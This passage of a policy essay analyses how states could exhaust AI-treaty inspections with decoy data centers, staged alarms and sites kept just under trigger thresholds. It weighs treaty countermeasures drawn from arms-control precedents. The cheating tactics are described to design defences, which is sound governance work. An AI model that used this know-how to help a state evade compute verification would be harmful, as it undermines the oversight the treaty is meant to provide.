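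Staff time also limits inspections. Twenty inspections a year would occupy the equivalent of about five full-time specialists in the low case and 27 in the high case. These are small numbers, but the specialists would be hard to replace quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW already loses expertise because its inspectors can serve only seven years, and the people an AI inspectorate would want could earn several times as much in industry. If a state staged ten alarms in one week, extra money would not produce ten trained teams by the following week.

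The claim is weaker for staged signals, and for small shells when inspections are expensive. It also assumes that governments will pay for cheap inspections, and the OPCW's experience suggests that they may not. Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from the usual 241, while trying to keep the budget from growing. India objected that the OPCW could carry out all 241 without a larger budget. The extra 31 inspections would have cost about €1 million at the rate implied by the 2027 budget, a trivial sum for the governments involved. An AI inspectorate could have similar trouble getting small sums, even when facing a state with billions to spend on decoys.

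Low inspection costs therefore help only if the treaty lets inspectors make more visits and someone has agreed in advance to pay for them.

### Lawful sites that look suspicious

A legal business that resembles a secret data center can pay for itself, whereas a dummy earns nothing. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Their owners built them to make money, so the American government could use them as camouflage at no cost. Like an AI data center, a mine has a cooling plant, a substation and a constant electrical load, and the heat in SatVu's image of the Texas mine comes from its normal operation.

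An ordinary cloud data center could also serve as a decoy. KPMG's figures for Spain put the base building at $6.7 million per megawatt and the owner's equipment at $3.5 million, or about $1 billion for 100 megawatts. Running a 30-megawatt site there costs $7.1 million a year excluding electricity, and this is 10 to 13 percent of revenue. That implies revenue of $55 million to $71 million a year, or $180 million to $240 million for 100 megawatts. After running costs, the owner would recover the $1 billion in about five to seven years, leaving aside land, tax, interest and any electricity that tenants don't pay for. Over the same period, an equipped dummy would cost at least $285 million and earn nothing.

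The claim that ambiguous but lawful sites are cheaper than dummies is therefore well supported. Lawful sites are also safer for the state, because a business with real customers has an innocent explanation. A hall of working computers also takes inspectors longer to check than an empty one.

But lawful sites are more useful for hiding a secret data center than for drawing inspectors away from it. The more factories or cryptocurrency mines a country has, the more believable a secret data center disguised as one becomes. Inspectors who know that a country has a hundred cryptocurrency mines would not rush to visit each one. A private mine also has owners, employees and customers who could show what it does, and inspectors may recognize mining machines quickly because they are built only for mining.

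A state could make a lawful site look more suspicious by staging activity around it. A few nights of guarded convoys to an existing cloud data center might cost $100,000, and inspectors who responded would find a hall full of real servers. If the inspection cost $5 million, the inspectorate would spend 50 times as much as the state.

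## Quota and cost rules that would resist exhaustion in an AI treaty

A fixed quota of 20 visits cancels the inspectorate's cost advantage over a state that builds decoys. Drafters of an AI treaty could change how visits are counted, add cheaper checks before visits, or penalize states that build decoys, but each of these rules would allow some other abuse.

The closest precedent for several of these rules is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft. Its negotiators worried that states might use up inspection quotas on purpose, so they wrote rules to prevent it.

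### Changing the quota

Suppose a country hides one real site among 60 decoys, and inspectors choose among the 61 at random. The table shows how different quota rules would affect their chances of finding the real site.

| Quota rule | Visits in the year | Chance of finding the real site that year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 visits, as in the draft treaty | 20 | 33% |
| The same, but the country's allies spend 6 at sites nobody suspects | 14 | 23% |
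| The same, but 5 are held back for a crisis that nobody declares | 15 | 25% |
| 20 visits plus 10 left over from the year before | 30 | 49% |
| 20 visits, with half of the empty ones restored | about 40 | 66% |
| No yearly limit, but only two teams at a time, each spending a week per site | 104 | 100%, within 31 weeks |

Abolishing the quota would stop decoys from using up a fixed number of visits, but it wouldn't protect staff time or credibility. UN inspectors in Iraq had unlimited visits, and Iraq still wore them down. Governments can request unlimited challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none has done so. A rival could also send inspectors to an AI company's data centers week after week to learn its secrets or disrupt its work.

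The CFE Treaty had yearly quotas, but it also limited how many inspection teams a country had to accept at once. The limit was usually two, according to the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, available on the Federation of American Scientists website. An AI treaty could keep the limit on simultaneous teams and drop the yearly quota. Decoys would then lengthen the queue of sites, but they couldn't use up the year's inspections. However, inspectors might take 31 weeks to reach the real site, and a secret training run there could be over by then.

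CFE quotas also grew with the size of a country's forces. In the treaty's final phase, a country had to accept inspections of 15 percent of its declared units and sites each year, and up to 23 percent of those inspections could be challenge inspections outside declared sites. A country with 400 declared sites therefore had to accept 60 inspections, of which 13 could be challenges. Undeclared decoys would not raise such a quota, but they would raise a quota of one visit for every three suspected sites, which would keep the yearly chance of discovery at about a third however many decoys the state built. Accusers would then have a reason to pad the list of suspected sites, so someone else would have to keep the list.

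A reserve for crises protects against a quota that runs out early, as Russia's did under the Vienna Document in March 2014. But it leaves fewer ordinary visits, and a state could stage the crisis too. Releasing five visits each quarter would avoid arguments about what counts as a crisis, but if the fifth visit was used in early January, a state could expect almost three months without another. The CFE Treaty is a partial precedent, because it allowed the most inspections when doubt was greatest. Inspectors could visit 20 percent of declared sites in the first 120 days, and the same share in the 120 days after the deadline for cutting forces. That was about six times the rate allowed in the three years between.

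Carrying unused visits into the next year would let an inspectorate save them for a year with many alarms and remove the incentive to use every visit before the year ends. Precedents are scarce. The CFE Treaty had no carry-over between periods, although FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary, notes that inspectors could put unused challenge inspections toward declared sites in the same period. Without a ceiling, a rival with a quota of 20 visits a year that saved ten a year for ten years could make 120 in the eleventh. A cap of 20 saved visits would prevent that, but a patient cheat could still stage a few alarms every year to keep inspectors from building up a reserve.

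### Friendly inspections

The CFE negotiators saw that allies could inspect each other and so leave fewer inspections for the other side. FAS's *Article XIV*, another part of the American commentary, calls these "friendly inspections." The treaty banned them if their purpose was to evade verification, and it limited each country to five inspections a year of any one ally. Inspections by allies still counted against the quota.

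The numerical limits alone would not have stopped a determined alliance. A Warsaw Pact country with 40 declared sites had to accept six inspections a year. No single state could use more than half of them, but two of its allies could have used up all six by making three visits each. The other side would have had to prove their motive. A revised treaty of 1999, published by the OSCE, applied the ban to all members rather than only to allies. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew forces from neighboring countries.

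An AI treaty could exclude visits by a host's allies from its inspection quota, so that the host could not use up other states' visits by inviting friendly inspectors. It would be hard to decide who counts as an ally, since a host could ask a neutral country to inspect it instead. The draft AI treaty already offers some protection because either member of its Executive Council can block a friendly inspection. If negotiators removed that veto to prevent paralysis, a rule about allies would become more important.

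### Restoring a wasted visit

Restoring visits would probably counter decoys better than any other change that keeps a yearly quota. A visit would not count against the quota if inspectors found an empty hall and the host could not explain its oversized substation. With a quota of 20, inspectors could make about 40 visits if half of all visits were restored, or about 100 if 80 percent were.

The CFE Treaty protected inspectors' quotas in some cases. A country could refuse a challenge inspection, but FAS's text says that a refused inspection did not count against the quota. An inspection also did not count if the team canceled it because delays beyond its control kept it from reaching the first site on time. Hosts had to explain any difference between the number of weapons at a declared site and the number they had reported. If inspectors could not resolve an ambiguity, they recorded it in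 their report, with photographs where these helped, but they did not get another visit, as they would under the AI rule.

A state would respond by preparing an explanation for each building, such as that a customer had backed out. The accuser's inspectors would be tempted to reject every explanation, which would turn a limited quota into an unlimited one, so someone neutral would have to judge. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the natural choice is the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's permanent staff, but either Council member can veto its decisions.

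### Asking first, then screening

An inspectorate can save visits and staff time by asking for an explanation before it sends inspectors, as Article XI of the draft allows. Sales contracts or a building permit might resolve the concern. But a guilty state could use the five-day response period to move chips or wipe records, so asking first should stay optional.

A treaty could also require states to file plans in advance for every new building with a power supply above 10 megawatts, whatever its purpose. This would extend a proposal by Baker and colleagues to look for hidden rooms in AI data centers using design information verification, an International Atomic Energy Agency practice in which inspectors check a facility against its plans. The owner of a decoy would then have to make up a business in the filing or break the filing rule. Governments would probably object to sharing plans of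 military sites and factories because the plans would be valuable to spies.

Inspectors can use a screening visit to test the host's claims. Suppose a country has one real site and ten decoys, and inspectors can make three full inspections. If they choose at random, they have a 3/11, or 27 percent, chance of finding the real site. If screening visits first clear eight decoys and never clear the real site, the inspectors can fully inspect all three remaining sites and are certain to find the real one.

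In practice, screening would sometimes be wrong. The next table assumes that inspectors use their three full inspections on sites that screening has not cleared, and any left over on randomly chosen cleared sites.

| Decoys cleared | Real site never cleared by mistake | Cleared 10% of the time | Cleared 30% of the time | Cleared 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 100% | 91% | 73% | 56% |
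| 5 of 10 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 2 of 10 | 33% | 30% | 23% | 17% |

Screening leaves inspectors worse off if it is too likely to clear the real site by mistake. If it clears only two decoys, inspectors do better without it when the chance of that mistake is above 18 percent. If it clears five decoys, the threshold is 45 percent.

Which row applies would depend largely on what the state uses as decoys. The top row is realistic for purpose-built dummies, which inspectors can dismiss at a glance, but a state that staged suspicious activity around working cloud data centers could push the inspectors toward the bottom row.

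Sampling could speed up visits to working sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting data center inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring. The same method could search for undeclared chips. If 50 of the 1,000 racks in a hall held undeclared chips, inspectors who opened 50 racks at random would find at least one of those racks about 93 percent of the time. They would also see less of the owner's equipment, which reduces the risk of espionage.

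The state could still cheat between the two stages by moving its chips into a building that inspectors had just cleared. The three full inspections would then find none. Inspectors could guard against this by watching the exits, revisiting some cleared buildings at random, and leaving little time between visits. Under the CFE Treaty, a team could go straight from one site to the next, and a team that made six inspections could stay in the country for up to nine and a half days.

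Screening visits would need their own allowance, much larger than the one for full inspections. Otherwise, a state with enough decoys could use up the screening visits instead.

### Charging the host

The draft treaty makes Executive Council members pay for the inspectorate. Under the CFE Treaty, inspecting states paid for their own travel to and from the host country and, according to FAS's copy of the cost rules, for any extra services they requested. Charging the host for inspections of sites it had failed to declare or explain would reverse that practice.

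The charge would protect the inspectorate's budget, but it would barely deter anyone from building an equipped decoy. Even a $5 million inspection would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a dummy with a substation and cooling plant. The charge could discourage staged signals, since a $100,000 convoy could bring the host a $5 million bill. But if the convoy drove to a declared cloud data center, the host would owe nothing because inspectors would find nothing undeclared.

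An accuser that expected the host to pay would also have less reason to be selective. A poor country might run up bills because its records were bad, even if it had no secret project. A fairer rule would charge the host only when it gave a false explanation or broke a clear filing rule. The inspectorate would still need money in advance, because a state trying to exhaust it would be unlikely to pay on time.

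### Making decoys a violation

Several treaties forbid states to hide things from satellites. In their database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral agreements. The CFE Treaty, which had 22 members, also banned concealment that impeded verification, so the precedent is somewhat broader than that count suggests. According to FAS, the treaty made an exception for cover that went with normal training, maintenance or operations.

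Such bans might not cover decoys, because a decoy is meant to be seen. An accuser could argue that a decoy impedes verification by drawing inspectors away from the real site, and the host could reply that it had concealed nothing. The draft AI treaty has the same gap, which negotiators could close by forbidding states to build or alter a site, or to stage activity, in order to make others suspect a violation.

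Anyone who accused a state of building a decoy would have to prove intent, because honest companies also abandon half-finished data centers and armies use dummy equipment in exercises. The best evidence would probably come from someone who had worked on the decoy. The draft treaty's whistleblower protections cover people who report evasion of verification, which might include a worker in a fake data center. The filing rule for large power supplies would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to show that the state had built a substation without filing plans.

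Extra inspections would be a fitting penalty. If each proven decoy gave inspectors five more visits in that country, a decoy that wasted one visit would, on average, lead to a net gain in visits whenever the chance of proof was above one in five. The draft's Article XI also lets the Council require more monitoring or make a violator give up AI hardware. A ban on decoys would let the Council act on a proven decoy before anyone found the real site. It would probably do little to deter a state with a secret training run, since that state is already breaking a more serious rule.

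Accusers could abuse the rule too. A government whose inspection found an empty building could call it a decoy to avoid embarrassment, and an innocent host would then face a second accusation. The burden of proof would therefore have to stay on the accuser.

### Reporting an empty visit without blame

If inspectors find nothing, the wording of their report can affect how much credibility the accuser loses. The CFE Treaty required reports to be "factual and standardised." Inspectors listed the site, their arrival and departure times, and the weapons they saw. The host's escorts could add comments, and the team signed the report before leaving. Inspectors did not have to state whether the request had been reasonable.

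An AI inspectorate could use the same format and add any feature the host had not explained. This would make it easier for governments to request a second inspection after the first had found nothing. The inspectorate could also choose some sites at random without saying which, so that outsiders could not tell whether an accusation had prompted the inspection of an empty building.

Neutral reports would not stop a host from announcing its innocence, as North Korea did after the visit to Kumchang-ri. They would also make careless or malicious requests less embarrassing. The inspectorate should therefore keep a private record of how often each source's tips proved right. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, such a record would have quickly shown that foreign intelligence tips rarely proved right.

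### Automatic triggers

A treaty could avoid the need for an accuser, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose in a 2026 Uppsala University article that grew out of a two-day research event. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

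Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new international inspectorate with three layers:

- a permanent monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and data that companies volunteer
- on-site inspections, which could be routine or follow from an anomaly or a government's request
- a challenge right that unusual computing activity sets off automatically, without any state having to accuse another

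Some argue that governments don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention fits this claim but can't confirm it, because states without a patron have escaped challenge inspections too.

Automatic triggers would protect credibility well, because no government would have made the accusation. They would also be easier to provoke, because no government would first consider whether the evidence looked too convenient. Suppose an unexplained load of 10 megawatts lasting a month sets off an inspection. A state could trigger one with a hall of heaters that used about $440,000 of electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour. Once it had built 20 such halls, it could use up the draft treaty's yearly quota for less than $9 million in electricity.

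Innocent sites such as cryptocurrency mines would also set off this trigger, but exempting them would give a state places to hide its chips. A cheating state that knew the threshold could keep a real cluster just below it.

Three changes would make triggers harder to exploit. First, an anomaly could lead to a screening visit that doesn't count against the quota, instead of a full inspection. Second, the inspectorate could select only a random share of anomalies for full inspection, so a state could not be sure which ones would use up visits. Third, the treaty could base triggers on evidence that is expensive to fake, such as chips missing from an official register. To stage such an alarm, a state would have to make real chips disappear from the register, which is itself a violation. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million.

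*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, offers some support for triggers. The researchers scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to automatic triggers, depth of access, the number of checks and the stages of a weapon's life covered. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet nuclear treaty, came first with about 59. The Open Skies Treaty scored 36, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, because of its automatic triggers and deep access. The researchers also think that reporting rules and triggers would transfer to AI more easily than intrusive inspections. But the scores measure what each agreement provides for, using weights the researchers chose, so they don't show that triggers catch more cheats.

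Wan and colleagues found that multilateral treaties tend to have weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. The strongest rules usually came from agreements in which both sides had equal reason to demand them. The United States and China might be in that position, but each would have to give up its veto over inspections on its own soil. The Uppsala proposal does not specify how to calibrate the triggers, and that calibration would largely determine how easily a state could set them off.

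### Tracking chips and staying on site

Inspectors would need fewer challenge inspections if they knew where most of the chips were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's verification report recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers don't train AI.

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues would create the necessary records. Within 120 days, each party would register every cluster above the size limit, with serial numbers where available, and then update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. That rule would prevent a dispute like the one Iraq caused by destroying weapons without keeping records.

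Good chip records also limit how many decoys would be believable. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that a million leading chips are untraced worldwide, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000. If tracking cut that number to 50,000, there could be at most five such clusters. If a country then had 20 suspicious buildings, analysts would know that most of them were innocent or fake, though they might not know which ones.

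Chips could also report their own location. A chip can exchange signals with several outside servers, and the delays show roughly where on Earth it is. But MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location. A state could do this to hide a cluster, or to create a false alarm by making legal chips appear to be somewhere else.

Standing monitors stay at a site permanently, so they need no accusation or quota. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Monitors at chip factories and the largest declared data centers could make it much harder to divert chips to a secret site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such physical access can often substitute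 for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

Permanent access also gives inspectors the best opportunity to spy, and it takes many people. Thirty monitors at each of 20 sites would come to 600, about six times the number of inspectors the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has, though cameras could replace some of the monitors. Monitoring known sites would not find chips that a state had hidden before the treaty began, so some challenge inspections would still be necessary.

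### How much cheating to plan for

Together, these safeguards might produce a treaty that no government would sign. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case planning. Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, say the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, although technology has also been a limit. On this view, negotiators should not design inspections around a state that would spend tens of billions of dollars on decoys, because the rules needed to stop it could be so intrusive that they prevent an agreement that would have worked against ordinary cheating.

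Scher and colleagues plan for worse cases because they believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once." If they are right, an inspection system that catches most cheats is not good enough. Panda and McKeon's argument is more persuasive for a treaty with smaller aims, such as slowing AI development, where one undetected training run would do limited harm.

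Negotiators could resist exhaustion with less burden on honest states by choosing rules that take effect only when someone causes a false alarm. Inspectors could regain visits spent on false alarms and receive extra visits after a proven decoy. These rules would burden an honest state little, provided a neutral body judged its explanations. Standing monitors, automatic triggers and unlimited inspections would burden honest states from the first day, so they are harder to justify unless negotiators expect determined cheating.
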